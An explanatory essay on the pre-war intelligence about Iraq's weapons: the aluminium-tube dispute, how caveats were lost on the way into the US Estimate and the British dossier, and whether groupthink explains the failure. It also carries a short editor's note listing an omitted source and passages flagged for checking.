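The CIA made up its mind quickly. On 10 April 2001 it wrote that the tubes "have little use other than for a uranium enrichment program", although it admitted that aluminium rotors would be a step backward from the steel ones Iraq had been about to mass-produce in 1991. This first analysis was largely the work of one centrifuge specialist. By the time of the Estimate, the CIA and the DIA were making these arguments, which the Senate Intelligence Committee later checked one by one:

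- The tubes' inner diameter nearly matched that of a centrifuge Gernot Zippe had designed in the 1950s. Their length and wall thickness resembled those of an older American design by Jesse Beams.
- The alloy, the dimensions and the tolerances (how far a tube may depart from its specified size) far exceeded what a rocket needed.
- Iraq had agreed to pay up to $17.50 a tube and was buying through intermediary countries to hide its identity.
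- Saddam was following the purchase personally.
- Iraq had tested the tubes under internal pressure, at a stress similar to that in a spinning rotor.

The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which housed the government's experts on conventional ground weapons, supported the CIA. Its analysts thought the tubes' walls were too thick and their tolerances too tight for rockets. This made the CIA's analysts more confident, but the center's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the rocket Iraq was already making.

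### The case for rockets

The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, published its own analysis a day after the CIA's first paper. It accepted that Iraq could turn the tubes into rotors but thought another use more likely. The tubes were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. Iraqi agents were also haggling and asking several suppliers for quotes, which looked more like an ordinary military purchase than a secret nuclear one.

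At first the Energy Department could not name a weapon that the tubes fitted. Within a month it had found one, Iraq's 81 mm Nasser rocket. Iraq had 160,000 tubes for this rocket in 1989 and still had 66,737 in 1996, when it declared them to UN inspectors. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed that the new tubes were probably for rockets too.

The Senate committee's figures allow a direct comparison:

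| | Tubes Iraq sought in 2001 | Rocket tubes Iraq declared in 1996 | Zippe rotor (closest version) | Beams rotor | Rotor Iraq built in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | 332 mm | about 900 mm | 651 mm |
| Inner diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 74.2 mm | 69.85 mm | 84 mm |
| Outer diameter | 81 mm | 81 mm | 76.2 mm | 76.2 mm | 96 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 1 mm | 3.175 mm | 6 mm |
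| Material | 7075-T6 aluminium | 7075-T6 aluminium | 2000-series aluminium | Duralumin | Duralumin |

The tubes match the rocket in every row, but they match no centrifuge in more than one or two. The similarities the CIA cited came from two different centrifuges. In the Estimate, the CIA's version of this comparison omitted the declared rocket tubes and listed Zippe's rotor wall as 2.8 mm thick, a figure the CIA had inferred from incomplete documents. Energy Department analysts asked Zippe, who said his rotor walls were never thicker than 1 mm. At the meeting to coordinate the Estimate, the same analysts asked which centrifuge design Iraq was supposed to be using. The CIA's centrifuge analyst replied that the Iraqis were "tricky" and that one could not speculate.

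The thick walls mattered because they would make the rotor about three times heavier. Nobody had enriched uranium in a cascade with rotors of this size and material. Iraq also already had drawings for a better machine, which German engineers had helped it build before 1991. The Energy Department calculated that Iraq would need more than 12,000 to 16,000 of the inferior machines to make enough uranium for one weapon a year. One of the department's analysts said his or her first reaction was that if Iraq really meant to make centrifuges this way, "we should just give them the tubes". Only Russia and a European consortium were known to run more than 10,000 centrifuges of any kind. Rotors also need end caps and bearings, and the senators found no report that Iraq was trying to buy the thousands required.

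Most of the CIA's other arguments were weak too. An American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a similar tube with looser tolerances. Iraq also used front companies to buy everyday goods it could have bought legally. The report of Saddam's interest came from a single foreign service, and two CIA officers who were at the meeting remembered the conversation differently. Engineers routinely pressure-test rocket casings but seldom test rotors that way.

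The tolerances were harder to explain. The senators agreed that Iraq had asked for tighter ones than rocket makers usually do. But rocket engineers at the Defense Department told the CIA in January 2003 that the tubes were perfectly usable for rockets. They later explained to Senate staff that inexperienced engineers tend to ask for more precision than they need.

One simple check available to the CIA was to compare Iraq's tubes with those of the Medusa, the Italian rocket Iraq had copied, which uses tubes of the same alloy and dimensions. According to the WMD Commission, a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges. The CIA's centrifuge analyst told Senate staff that he had twice tried and failed to get information from the foreign government concerned. Both accounts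 may be true, but the CIA had still not made the comparison when it published its fullest case for centrifuges in September 2002.

### The CIA's own test

In September 2002 the CIA asked outside contractors for their opinion of the tubes. The contractors received a stack of CIA papers on 16 September and reported the next day that the tubes suited centrifuges and seemed wrong for rockets. They had not discussed the data with any other agency.

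The CIA also paid contractors to spin the tubes to see whether they were strong enough for a centrifuge. Before the Estimate, one tube had reached 60,000 revolutions per minute. In January 2003 the CIA reported that another had run for two hours at 90,000, the working speed of a Zippe centrifuge with a rotor of about the same diameter.

The agency corrected that report in May, partly because of questions from the Energy Department. The agency had described five tests, but there had been 31. One tube had run at 90,000 revolutions per minute without visible damage, but only for 65 minutes. In three more tests, the tubes reached speeds between 95,000 and 100,100 before vibration deformed them.

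These results gave little support to the CIA's case. A rotor in an enrichment plant has to run day and night for years, so the Energy Department wanted one that would survive 108,000 revolutions per minute, about 20 per cent above normal speed. The few tubes that the contractors properly tested to destruction failed well below that. One of the department's analysts compared the CIA's reasoning to revving a car briefly to 6,500 revolutions per minute and concluding that it could cross the country at that engine speed.

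The CIA had not asked the Energy Department to take part in the tests. When Senate staff asked why, the CIA's centrifuge analyst said that his agency had funded the work and that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". Every agency already accepted, from basic engineering calculations, that a well-made tube of this alloy could spin fast enough, so there was little left to prove even if he meant only a technical point. A test can help to decide between two explanations only if they predict different results. A successful test could not have shown whether Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges or for the Nasser rocket, because a tube that worked perfectly as a rotor would still have fitted the rocket.

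Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* blames much of the nuclear misjudgement on "sheer technical incompetence", including simple numerical mistakes. The wrong figure for Zippe's walls and the Army analysts' ignorance of Iraq's own rocket support that view. But incompetence alone should produce errors in both directions, and nearly all the important errors about the tubes favoured centrifuges. Some also persisted after the Energy Department had pointed them out. The analysts' confidence in their conclusion better explains why they did not correct mistakes that began in ignorance.

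### The inspectors' finding and the "cover story"

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency made the tubes a main focus of its work. Its inspectors saw Iraqis making rockets at the Nasser plant, and a spot check found 13,000 finished rockets made from the older tubes. Many of the unused tubes had corroded because the Iraqis had stored them outdoors, and the Iraqis said they would run out of sound tubes in 12 to 18 months. The corrosion and the expected shortage explained why they wanted more tubes, now with a protective coating.

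The inspectors also found an explanation for the tolerances. An engineer told them that his ministry had ordered improvements to the rocket without significant changes to its design. Since Iraq already had the other parts, he could improve only the tolerances. The inspectors checked this against the paperwork and found that every request to the ministry for a change in tolerances matched a request to potential suppliers.

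On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that extensive investigation had found no evidence of any use for the tubes other than rockets. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reported that the senators reached the same conclusion in 2004. The inspectors told Senate staff they could not completely rule out centrifuges, but only the rocket explanation fitted everything they had seen.

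American analysts rejected the finding in assessments that went mostly to senior policymakers. After the Estimate, the CIA told policymakers that the rocket explanation was probably an Iraqi "cover story". It suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the dispute among American agencies. The Army's analysts reasoned that Iraq was claiming to want rockets because it knew its nuclear plans had been exposed.

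The WMD Commission faulted the logic of some analysts, who now held a theory that no evidence could count against because they read both confirming and contradictory facts as support for it. They took even signs of a non-nuclear purpose as proof that Iraq was hiding a nuclear one.

It was reasonable to distrust Iraq's denial, but the denial should have left the odds unchanged. Iraq was about equally likely to say the tubes were for rockets whether that was true or it was hiding a plan to make centrifuge rotors. The denial would have counted in favour of centrifuges only if Iraq was more likely to mention rockets when lying than when telling the truth, and nobody gave a reason to think so.

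By contrast, physical evidence such as the thousands of finished rockets and the stocks of identical tubes dating back to 1989 was much more likely to exist if Iraq used such tubes for rockets. To dismiss this evidence as part of a deception, an analyst would have to suppose that Iraq had run a real rocket programme for more than a decade partly to disguise a purchase it had not yet made. Even then, the analyst would have to explain the missing end caps and bearings.

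The Iraq Survey Group's post-war work left some questions unanswered. The rocket programme had used less precise tubes in the past, and just before the war it was accepting poorer ones made in Iraq, which raised doubts about whether it needed such precise imported ones. The Group attributed the continued purchases largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear. The head of Iraq's military industries made unreasonable demands, so a production engineer tightened the specifications to protect himself from blame. The Group also found that Iraq already had 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, 120 mm in diameter. A larger diameter would have been better for centrifuges, but Iraq was using the shafts in its rocket work.

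The Estimate applied similar reasoning to all of Iraq's weapons programmes. In one key judgement, it said that the agencies were seeing only part of Iraq's efforts because Iraq hid them so well. It thus treated a lack of evidence as a sign that the programmes were larger than they looked. The senators pointed out that analysts did not have enough information to tell a hidden programme from a dormant one.

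### From "could" to "does"

The agencies agreed that Iraq could use the tubes in centrifuges. According to the WMD Commission, this agreement led many CIA and DIA analysts to think they had evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Senate committee found that analysts treated other dual-use goods the same way, presuming without evidence that "if Iraq could do something to advance its WMD capabilities, it would".

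An engineer can judge what a tube could do by examining it. Inferring what a government means to do with the tube is a separate step, and it requires evidence about people and organisations, such as an order, the name of the plant that will receive the goods, or purchases of the other parts. For Iraq's tubes, nearly all such evidence pointed to the Nasser plant.

Britain's JIC was more careful not to treat what the tubes could do as proof of what they were for. According to the WMD Commission, the JIC agreed with the Estimate that the tubes would suit a centrifuge after some modification, but noted that no definitive intelligence connected them with a nuclear programme. The Committee of Privy Counsellors thought the JIC had been right to consider a nuclear use and had properly reflected the doubts about it, though the dossier's passage on the tubes was less careful. The JIC had no special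 access to Iraq's rocket plants that would explain its caution.

The Estimate also treated the rest of its nuclear evidence as showing what Iraq was doing, when it showed only what Iraq could be doing. Iraq was trying to buy magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, all of which can be used in a centrifuge plant. However, none of the reports named a nuclear user, and some connected the magnets with Iraq's missile programme. The Estimate stated that many staff at the planned magnet factory had worked on centrifuges before 1991. They had actually worked on enriching uranium with electromagnets, a different method, so they may have been there simply because they understood magnets. The Estimate also cited a televised speech as evidence that Saddam had renewed contact with Iraq's atomic energy commission, but in that speech he had praised engineers for their work on medicines.

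The Energy Department, which had been right about the tubes, accepted this weaker evidence along with the Niger reporting, although it conceded that nothing showed the magnets were for nuclear work. Its technical knowledge helped it judge what the tubes were suited for, but helped much less in judging what Saddam intended. Of the agencies that took part in the Estimate, only the State Department's intelligence bureau withheld its agreement on both questions.

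### How layering hid the uncertainty

A judgement about intent can become the starting point for further judgements. The Estimate's date for an Iraqi bomb, 2007 to 2009, rested on the judgement that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The agencies had long thought that Iraq would need five to seven years after a full restart to make enough uranium. The officer in charge of the Estimate told Senate staff that this period had begun in 2002, which gives the published dates. For most agencies, the main evidence of a restart was the tubes.

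The Senate committee took its example of layering from the chemical weapons judgements. Analysts saw the presence of a certain kind of tanker truck as a sign that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. They then took the movements as a sign that Iraq was making these weapons again, and took renewed production as a reason to believe in a large new stockpile. In the Estimate, the agencies put the stockpile at up to 500 metric tons and said much of it had been added in the past year, but admitted that they had little specific information about it. Tanker trucks can also carry water or fuel, and if that was all these trucks were carrying, the later inferences lost their support.

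Some arithmetic shows how much certainty such a chain can lose. The figures are illustrative and do not come from the Estimate. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the trucks mean weapons movements. If they do, there is a 70 per cent chance that Iraq has resumed production, and if it has, a 70 per cent chance that it has built up a large new stockpile. The probability that all three are true is

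0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343,

or about 34 per cent. An analyst who treats the first two steps as settled will report the stockpile as 70 per cent likely. He will therefore call it probable when the chain makes it about half that likely. Each step looks reasonable on its own, so a reviewer who checks them separately may not notice.

This does not mean that the chance of any stockpile at all is 34 per cent. Iraq might have kept old weapons from before 1991, for example. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of this whenever the chain fails at some point. The total probability of a stockpile is then

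0.343 + (0.657 × 0.2) = 0.474,

or about 47 per cent. But old weapons would not support the Estimate's claim that Iraq had added much of the stockpile in the past year. For that claim, the relevant figure is still 34 per cent.

Layering also happened between agencies. The CIA cited the Army's rocket experts to support its view of the tubes. The CIA's contractors cited them too, and the Estimate gave their analysis a separate box. On the question of rockets, they were all repeating one mistaken assessment, though a reader could have thought that several expert bodies had each reached the same conclusion. The Army's analyst on Iraq had not read the Energy Department's papers and knew its position only from the CIA and the DIA, which strongly disagreed with it. His center did not attend the meeting that coordinated the Estimate, where the DIA represented it.

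## How were doubts lost before leaders and the public read the results?

Many of the doubts about Iraq's weapons were written down. British reports included warnings about their sources, the JIC acknowledged in its papers that the intelligence was thin, and American analysts wrote "we assess" before their conclusions. Many of these caveats disappeared as officials turned reports into assessments, assessments into summaries, and summaries into public documents.

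### What the Estimate stated as fact

An analyst should tell policymakers what he knows, what he does not know and what he thinks, and make sure they can tell which is which. The Senate Intelligence Committee pointed out that this rule, often credited to Colin Powell, is much older. In 1964 Sherman Kent, who then led the office that produced the Estimates, wrote that readers should be able to separate what was known for certain from reasoned judgement, and see how sure the writers were of each judgement.

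The senators' account of the Iraq evidence follows this rule:

- The agencies knew that Iraq had weapons programmes before 1991, had lied to inspectors about them and had still not accounted for everything. They also knew that it was trying to import dual-use goods and was using sites from the old programmes.
- They did not know whether Iraq had kept any old weapons, what the dual-use goods were for, or whether many of the attempted purchases had succeeded.
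- They thought that Iraq had kept weapons and was making more.

The senators considered that last belief reasonable, given Iraq's past behaviour, but they objected that the Estimate presented it as fact. It said flatly that Iraq "has" chemical and biological weapons and "is reconstituting" its nuclear programme.

The Estimate's key judgements were often more certain than the chapters they summarised. A State Department weapons analyst said the agencies had failed to coordinate these judgements properly, which worried him because many readers read only the key judgements. A CIA nuclear analyst wished he had added a caveat to the claim that Iraq was vigorously pursuing uranium. Another key judgement was that Iraq had rebuilt its chemical industry primarily to support chemical weapons. A CIA chemical weapons analyst told Senate staff that she and her colleagues did not believe this, only that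 the weapons programme was benefiting from the rebuilding.

Where the Estimate expressed uncertainty, its wording sometimes implied that Iraq had more weapons than the agencies could see. The key judgement that the agencies were seeing only part of Iraq's efforts had this effect, as did the range of 100 to 500 metric tons for the chemical stockpile. Readers expect a range to cover the plausible answers, but this one left out zero, which was close to the truth. Only the word "probably" indicated that there might be no stockpile.

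The agencies had conveyed their doubts better before. In October 1997 their joint committee on nuclear intelligence judged that Iraq would need five to seven years to make the material for a bomb. According to the WMD Commission, the committee reported in the same paper "no firm evidence" that Iraq had restarted its programme. The committee could not say whether the five to seven years had already begun. Readers could see that the truth might be better or worse than the central judgement.

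### The American White Paper

When Senator Durbin asked for the Estimate, he also asked for an unclassified summary to help the public understand the issue. The CIA issued a public White Paper in October 2002, but it was not simply a shortened Estimate. According to Prados's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, a draft already existed in July, two months before Congress asked for the Estimate.

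The secret Estimate usually introduced the agencies' conclusions with words such as "we assess that". The public White Paper left out those words and stated the conclusions as facts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

On chemical weapons, the agencies wrote in the Estimate, "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard and three nerve agents. The public White Paper changed this to "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents", followed by "probably including" and the same four agents. The White Paper was therefore more cautious about which agents Iraq was making but less cautious about whether it was making any. The second question mattered far more, and the agencies got it wrong. The public could not notice the change because the Estimate was secret.

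### How the British assessments hardened

In Britain, the warnings began with the raw reports. The British political scientist Philip Davies (2005) explains in *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery* that SIS officers have to distinguish what a source saw personally from hearsay and opinion. The JIC's paper of 15 March 2002 also warned that the intelligence on Iraq's weapons was "sporadic and patchy".

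The JIC's judgements became firmer in August and September. On 21 August it produced a paper, at the Ministry of Defence's request, on how Saddam might respond to an American-led attack. The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that this paper relied more firmly than before on the premise that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and would use them. The JIC based its conclusions mainly on its own judgement and partly on one human intelligence report.

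A second paper, on 9 September, opened with the key judgement that Iraq had a chemical and biological weapons capability and that Saddam was prepared to use it. Four new reports from three sources had contributed to the firmer tone. Most of the informants behind the first report had assumed, without direct knowledge, that Iraq had chemical weapons. Another source supplied two reports, which passed on what was "common knowledge" in his circle and largely repeated each other. The last report concerned the mobile fermentation equipment. Butler's committee was struck by how thin this evidence was. It also noticed that the JIC had not mentioned a suggestion in one of the reports that most Iraqi leaders doubted whether they could use such weapons.

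Both papers were partly worst-case assessments, which made sense because a commander has to protect his troops against weapons that the enemy may not have. But anyone judging whether Iraq had the weapons needed to know the most likely answer, and the 9 September paper strongly influenced a public document on that question.

### From the JIC's papers to the dossier

Tony Blair commissioned the dossier on 3 September, and the government published it on 24 September, when Parliament returned to debate Iraq. The JIC had never produced a public document before. Butler's committee printed extracts from the dossier beside the secret assessments, which makes it possible to follow individual claims:

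| Subject | JIC assessments | The dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the intelligence | "Sporadic and patchy" (March); "remains limited", with much of the paper based on judgement (September) | Intelligence cannot reveal everything, but it gives "a fuller picture" of Iraq's plans and capabilities |
| Nuclear programme | "Very little intelligence", but the JIC still judges that Iraq is pursuing a weapon | "Iraq continues to work on developing nuclear weapons" |
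| Chemical agents | Iraq could make mustard within weeks and nerve agents within months; sarin and VX would depend heavily on hidden stocks of ingredients | Iraq can produce mustard, sarin, VX and two other nerve agents; no explicit mention of the doubt about ingredients |
| Mobile plants | Iraq has fermentation systems that could go on trailers or rail cars and "could produce" biological agents | Iraq has developed mobile laboratories for military use, which corroborates earlier reports |
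| Warheads for short-range missiles | One report suggests that Iraq has lost the ability to make effective chemical and biological warheads and would need six months to recover it | It is unclear whether Iraq has such warheads, but it has the expertise to make them |

The dossier also left out the JIC's point that Iraq would need to re-engineer the aluminium tubes substantially before they could serve as centrifuge rotors. Without that information, the purchase looked much more like evidence of a nuclear programme.

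The Committee of Privy Counsellors found that most of the dossier's statements, including those on ballistic missiles, fairly reflected earlier JIC assessments. The dossier also made clear that Iraq could not build a nuclear weapon without buying key equipment and materials. The committee mainly criticised the dossier for omitting warnings about how little intelligence there was, and called this omission a serious weakness.

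Even in the secret papers, these warnings were easy to miss. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had already noted that the 9 September paper left them out of its key judgements, and Butler's committee found the same omission in the March and August papers. The JIC had put the warnings in the body of the text, where experienced readers would find them, but the public did not have that text.

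The dossier's opening chapter, on the role of intelligence, may have made matters worse. It explained that the government could not publish all the detail because it had to protect its sources. A reader could easily conclude that the secret evidence was stronger than the published summary, and Blair encouraged this impression when he told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative". But the unpublished evidence was no firmer. Butler's committee, which had read all the material, concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the "outer limits" of the intelligence, though not beyond them.

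### The 45-minute claim

The best-known claim in the dossier started as a short passage in the JIC's paper of 9 September. The JIC wrote that intelligence indicated that Iraq's chemical and biological munitions "could be with military units and ready for firing within 20 ...".

The claim appeared in the dossier four times, in varying wording, including once in Blair's foreword and once in the executive summary. According to one passage in the main text, Iraq's forces "are able to deploy these weapons" within 45 minutes of a decision to do so. In that passage, "are able to" replaced the JIC's "could be", and "weapons" replaced "munitions".

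The change from "munitions" to "weapons" mattered because, in the Committee of Privy Counsellors' definitions, munitions are items such as shells, bombs and warheads, while weapons include the systems that deliver them. Readers can infer little about range from a claim about how quickly soldiers can fire munitions already held by their unit. The dossier also claimed that Iraq had missiles that could reach Cyprus and Israel, and readers could not tell from the 45-minute passages whether the claim applied to those missiles or only to short-range arms.

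The claim also wasn't good evidence that Iraq had any such weapons. An army can have a plan for firing chemical shells without having the shells, and an informant who describes the plan may assume the shells exist. But a precise number sounds like inside knowledge, so the claim probably made the rest of the dossier more convincing than it should have been.

Butler's committee concluded that the claim needed significant clarification before it went into the dossier, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee added that the claim's inclusion had led to suspicions that officials chose it for its "eye-catching character".

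### The report Brian Jones could not see

Dr Brian Jones led the Defence Intelligence Staff's specialists on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Shortly before the government published the dossier, he objected in writing to its wording. He thought the draft stated too firmly that Iraq was producing chemical agents, and was also unhappy with how it expressed the 45-minute claim.

He was told in reply that another report removed the doubt about production, but that it was too sensitive for him and his staff to see. This was the first report from the SIS source "on trial", and it had reassured the people drafting the dossier.

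Those people were relying most on the evidence that the specialists had the least chance to examine. SIS had a legitimate reason to restrict the report, since a leak could have endangered the source. But Jones's staff already handled secret intelligence, and SIS could have shown the report to one or two of them. They might not have discovered that it was false, since SIS itself didn't discover this until July 2003, but they could have considered whether its technical content made sense and whether one report from an untested source justified such firm language.

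Butler's committee agreed that Jones was right to raise his concerns. It thought senior managers should have arranged for the experts to see the report instead of judging its significance themselves.

### The President's daily briefs

The Estimate was not President Bush's main source of intelligence. When Senator Richard Lugar said in September 2002 that the President did not have an Estimate on Iraq, George Tenet replied that he saw the President "every morning, six days a week". Those meetings included the President's Daily Brief.

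The WMD Commission found many of the same flaws in the articles on Iraq's weapons as in other intelligence papers, along with problems in their format. The articles were so short that they had little room for doubt or nuance, and their headlines, written to catch the reader's attention, had none. Repeating claims from a single source made this worse because the repetition looked like confirmation.

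A daily brief has to be short, but a writer can state in a few words that a claim comes from a single unvetted source, or that today's article adds no independent evidence. Without such a note, readers have to remember the sources behind each earlier article, and those articles may not have identified them.

Format does not explain every lost doubt, such as the concerns about Curveball that never reached Powell.

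### The case for plain conclusions

Ministers have good reason to want clear conclusions, because they often have to make decisions quickly and a paper that describes everything as possible doesn't help them. Caveats can also protect the author more than they inform the reader. If every sentence contains one, readers learn to skip them, including the ones that matter. American agencies therefore try to write Estimates "without unnecessary hedging or ambiguity", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee.

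This defence justifies cutting vague qualifications, but not the ones that show how much evidence there is. The CIA trains its analysts to put the main point first and to state clearly how confident they are in it. "We think Iraq has kept chemical weapons, but we have no direct evidence of it" is a plain conclusion that a minister can act on, perhaps by ordering protective suits for the troops and pressing for further inspections. He would have less reason to press for inspections if he were told only that "Iraq has chemical weapons".

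The senators gave another practical reason for describing the gaps. Policymakers decide where to spend money on collecting intelligence, and they cannot direct it at gaps they don't know about.

### Separating assessment from advocacy

The dossier had to serve two purposes. The British government wanted to use it to argue for its policy, while the JIC wanted to publish a neutral account of the intelligence. Combining these purposes was risky even if everyone acted in good faith and nobody in government pressed the JIC for stronger wording.

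The JIC took charge of the dossier because its chairman, John Scarlett, and the government's security and intelligence co-ordinator, Sir David Omand, wanted to make sure the text reflected the intelligence properly and gave away no secrets. The government also gained credibility from the arrangement. Alastair Campbell, Blair's communications chief, told Scarlett that the dossier had to be, and be seen to be, the work of Scarlett's team.

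Many witnesses told the Committee of Privy Counsellors that there had been no real alternative to the JIC's endorsement, since the public would have distrusted a document about intelligence without it. But in October 2001 the government had published its case that al-Qaeda was responsible for the September 11 attacks without publicly referring to the JIC. The committee accepted that the earlier document had faced less scepticism. That difference weakens the precedent, but it also shows why the JIC's name was so valuable in 2002, when the government's case was more open to dispute.

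The committee concluded that publishing the dossier under the JIC's name had been a mistake, and that "more weight was placed on the intelligence than it could bear". Davies summarises the committee as finding that publishing intelligence to persuade the public was a bad idea that should never happen again. The committee itself was less absolute. It recognised the argument that governments would face more demands to publish intelligence, and asked them to explain the limits of the material and separate assessment from advocacy more clearly.

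It suggested three ways of doing this:

1. The government writes the document and asks the JIC to check the intelligence in it. The published text acknowledges that it draws on intelligence but does not carry the JIC's name.
2. The government publishes its document with the intelligence material, and the JIC's endorsement of that material, shown separately.
3. The JIC publishes its own assessment with all the usual caveats, and the government makes its case in a different document.

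The first option keeps the JIC out of public argument, but readers have to trust the government's account of what the intelligence shows. The second tells readers which passages the JIC stands behind, though the surrounding argument may still gain some of the JIC's authority. Only the third lets readers compare the government's claims with the full assessment, including its caveats. It would have exposed most of the differences between the JIC's papers and the dossier in September 2002. Its main drawback is that assessors who know they are writing for the public might soften or sharpen their judgements in anticipation of the debate.

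After the committee reported, Blair told Parliament that the evidence had been "less certain, less well-founded than was stated at the time", according to the Arms Control Association.

*Note for the editor, not part of the section: I left out chapter X of the Senate report. The research notes record a refusal of that chapter with an instruction not to look for it under another address, and nothing shows that this was lifted. The White Paper comparison therefore covers only the passage in the Los Angeles Times excerpt; the full comparison can go in if you clear the chapter. The passages on Jones's dissent, the tubes' re-engineering, the committee's verdict on using the JIC's name and its three options rest wholly or partly on my background knowledge, because the researcher did not reach those parts of the Butler Review. Please check them before publication.*

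## Was it groupthink?

American analysts argued for more than a year about aluminium tubes, but hardly at all about whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. No agency dissented from the Estimate's judgement that it did. The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed this agreement on groupthink. In *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006), the political scientist Robert Jervis criticised the official inquiries for political bias and excessive hindsight. He also rejected the groupthink label in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). Jervis was partly an insider, since he had led a small team that studied the failure and chaired a panel that advises the CIA on releasing old documents.

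The dispute matters because the two explanations call for different remedies. If close colleagues kept quiet about their doubts to preserve harmony, outside reviewers would probably have helped. If people everywhere were drawing the same wrong conclusion from the same history, most outsiders would have drawn it too.

### What Janis meant

The American psychologist Irving Janis developed the theory of groupthink in the early 1970s from studies of foreign-policy disasters. One was the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Able advisers went along with the plan, though some of them privately doubted it. Janis argued that people in a close group can come to care more about agreeing than about examining the alternatives. They then keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement, explain away warnings and pressure anyone who objects.

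He did not think that every group that agrees has this problem. The main condition is cohesion, meaning that members value belonging to the group and want to stay in it. Janis thought that a cohesive group was more likely to go wrong in these circumstances:

- The group has little contact with outside opinion, and its members have similar backgrounds.
- The leader makes a preferred answer known early, and no procedure obliges members to examine others.
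- Members are under stress, perhaps after a recent failure, and see little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's.

A unanimous mistake is not enough to show groupthink. People can agree because they have all seen the same misleading evidence. To tell groupthink from shared bad evidence, an investigator needs to know whether members held back doubts and whether people outside the group saw the matter differently.

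### The senators' evidence

The Senate committee's third conclusion was that the agencies suffered from a "collective presumption" that Iraq had active and growing weapons programmes. The senators recognised several of Janis's symptoms of groupthink. Analysts had considered few alternatives, gathered information selectively, rationalised together, and faced pressure to conform or withhold criticism.

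The evidence is strongest for selective gathering of information. Officers who collected human intelligence had no guidance to find out whether Iraq had forbidden weapons. They were told to find out how much Iraq was making and where it hid its stocks, on the assumption that the weapons existed. When a source denied that the programmes existed, analysts and collectors assumed that he was lying or didn't know. A former manager in the CIA's Iraq weapons task force told Senate staff that, looking back, he thought the agency had tended to dismiss such people as repeating the Iraqi party line.

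The denials deserved some doubt, since an Iraqi who contradicted Saddam's official story could be risking his life. But many of the sources who confirmed the weapons had motives too, such as wanting asylum. If an agency discounts only the denials, its files will fill up with confirmations whether or not the weapons exist.

Jervis writes that when British intelligence received early reports of a new German weapon during the Second World War, it phrased its questions to other agents neutrally so that they could not tell what London expected to hear. In early 2002 the CIA told its officers around the world to look for information about Iraq's weapons, apparently without taking this precaution.

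Analysts were also quick to suspect any activity by scientists who had worked on the old programmes, and gave little thought to the possibility that Iraq was simply finding work for idle experts. They made a similar mistake about front companies, which Iraq also used for legitimate purchases. The American analysts who monitored the UN's oil-for-food programme knew several innocent or merely corrupt reasons why Iraq did this. The UN often refused goods with a possible weapons use, its procedures were slow, and secret deals made it easier for Iraqi officials to take a cut.

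The agencies could challenge assumptions like these with a red team, a group that managers assign to attack the prevailing view, or a devil's advocate, one person with the same job. The senators found that nobody had used either on the basic belief that Iraq had active programmes. Managers, from immediate supervisors up to the Director of Central Intelligence, were in a poor position to order such a challenge because they mostly shared the belief.

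A senior official defended the lack of outside review by saying that outsiders would have been an "amen chorus". The official was probably right about what most of them believed, but a reviewer can agree with a conclusion and still find a weakness in it. Someone who was sure that Iraq had mobile biological plants could still have asked how many people had seen one.

The committee's evidence that people withheld criticism is weaker. The dissents in the Estimate show that agencies could object in writing, and one analyst who failed to join a dissent blamed haste. The senators' best-documented finding is that a shared assumption affected what people looked for and what they believed, which can happen without anyone suppressing a doubt.

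### Was there a group?

Jervis writes that the diagnosis of groupthink, taken literally, is "simply incorrect". Janis's theory is about small, tightly knit groups. Individuals did much of the work on Iraq in relative isolation, and many of the groups that met were large and their members kept changing. The four officers who managed the Estimate were a small group, but they built it largely from papers other people had written.

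Jervis accepts that the senators were using "groupthink" loosely, to mean that people conformed and drew confidence from one another, and he thinks there is much to this. But he points out that the agencies did not simply follow each other on the tubes or the drone. He adds that agreement is often justified, because it is reasonable to take a belief seriously when several careful and intelligent colleagues hold it. He also suspects that agencies agree just as much when they are right, in which case a high level of agreement alone cannot explain a failure.

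Some parts of the system may have come closer to Janis's description. Jervis's 2006 article cites reports, gathered by the WMD Commission, of pressure to conform inside the CIA. It also cites an argument that the State Department's intelligence bureau, unlike the CIA, had a culture that encouraged dissent. That argument fits the nuclear debate, in which the bureau dissented, but not the debate on chemical and biological weapons, in which it went along with everyone else.

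The groupthink explanation is harder to reconcile with what outsiders believed. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also thought that Iraq had active programmes. According to Jervis, nobody, including opponents of the war and analysts in the Arab world, proposed an account of Saddam's behaviour close to the one historians now accept. These people had no wish to please colleagues in Washington, and some would have been glad to prove them wrong.

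A few people doubted the consensus. Hans Blix, who led the UN's inspectors for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, recalled that President Jacques Chirac of France was one of them. Chirac remarked that intelligence services "intoxicate each other".

### Why separate services agreed

The services agreed partly because they were not fully independent, as Chirac's remark suggests. Curveball's reports went from Germany to the United States and Britain, and a liaison service passed on the Niger reports. Before 1998 the agencies had also relied heavily on the same UN inspectors. Some of the apparent agreement therefore came from counting the same source more than once.

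But shared reports explain only part of the agreement. Other countries had some different information and still reached the same general conclusion, though perhaps with less confidence. Jervis thinks this happened because the conclusion was so plausible. Saddam had used chemical weapons effectively against Iran. He had built secret programmes before 1991 and lied about them, and he still had money, skilled technicians and a network for buying equipment. He also obstructed inspectors even though this did his country great harm, and it was hard to see why he would do that if he had nothing to hide.

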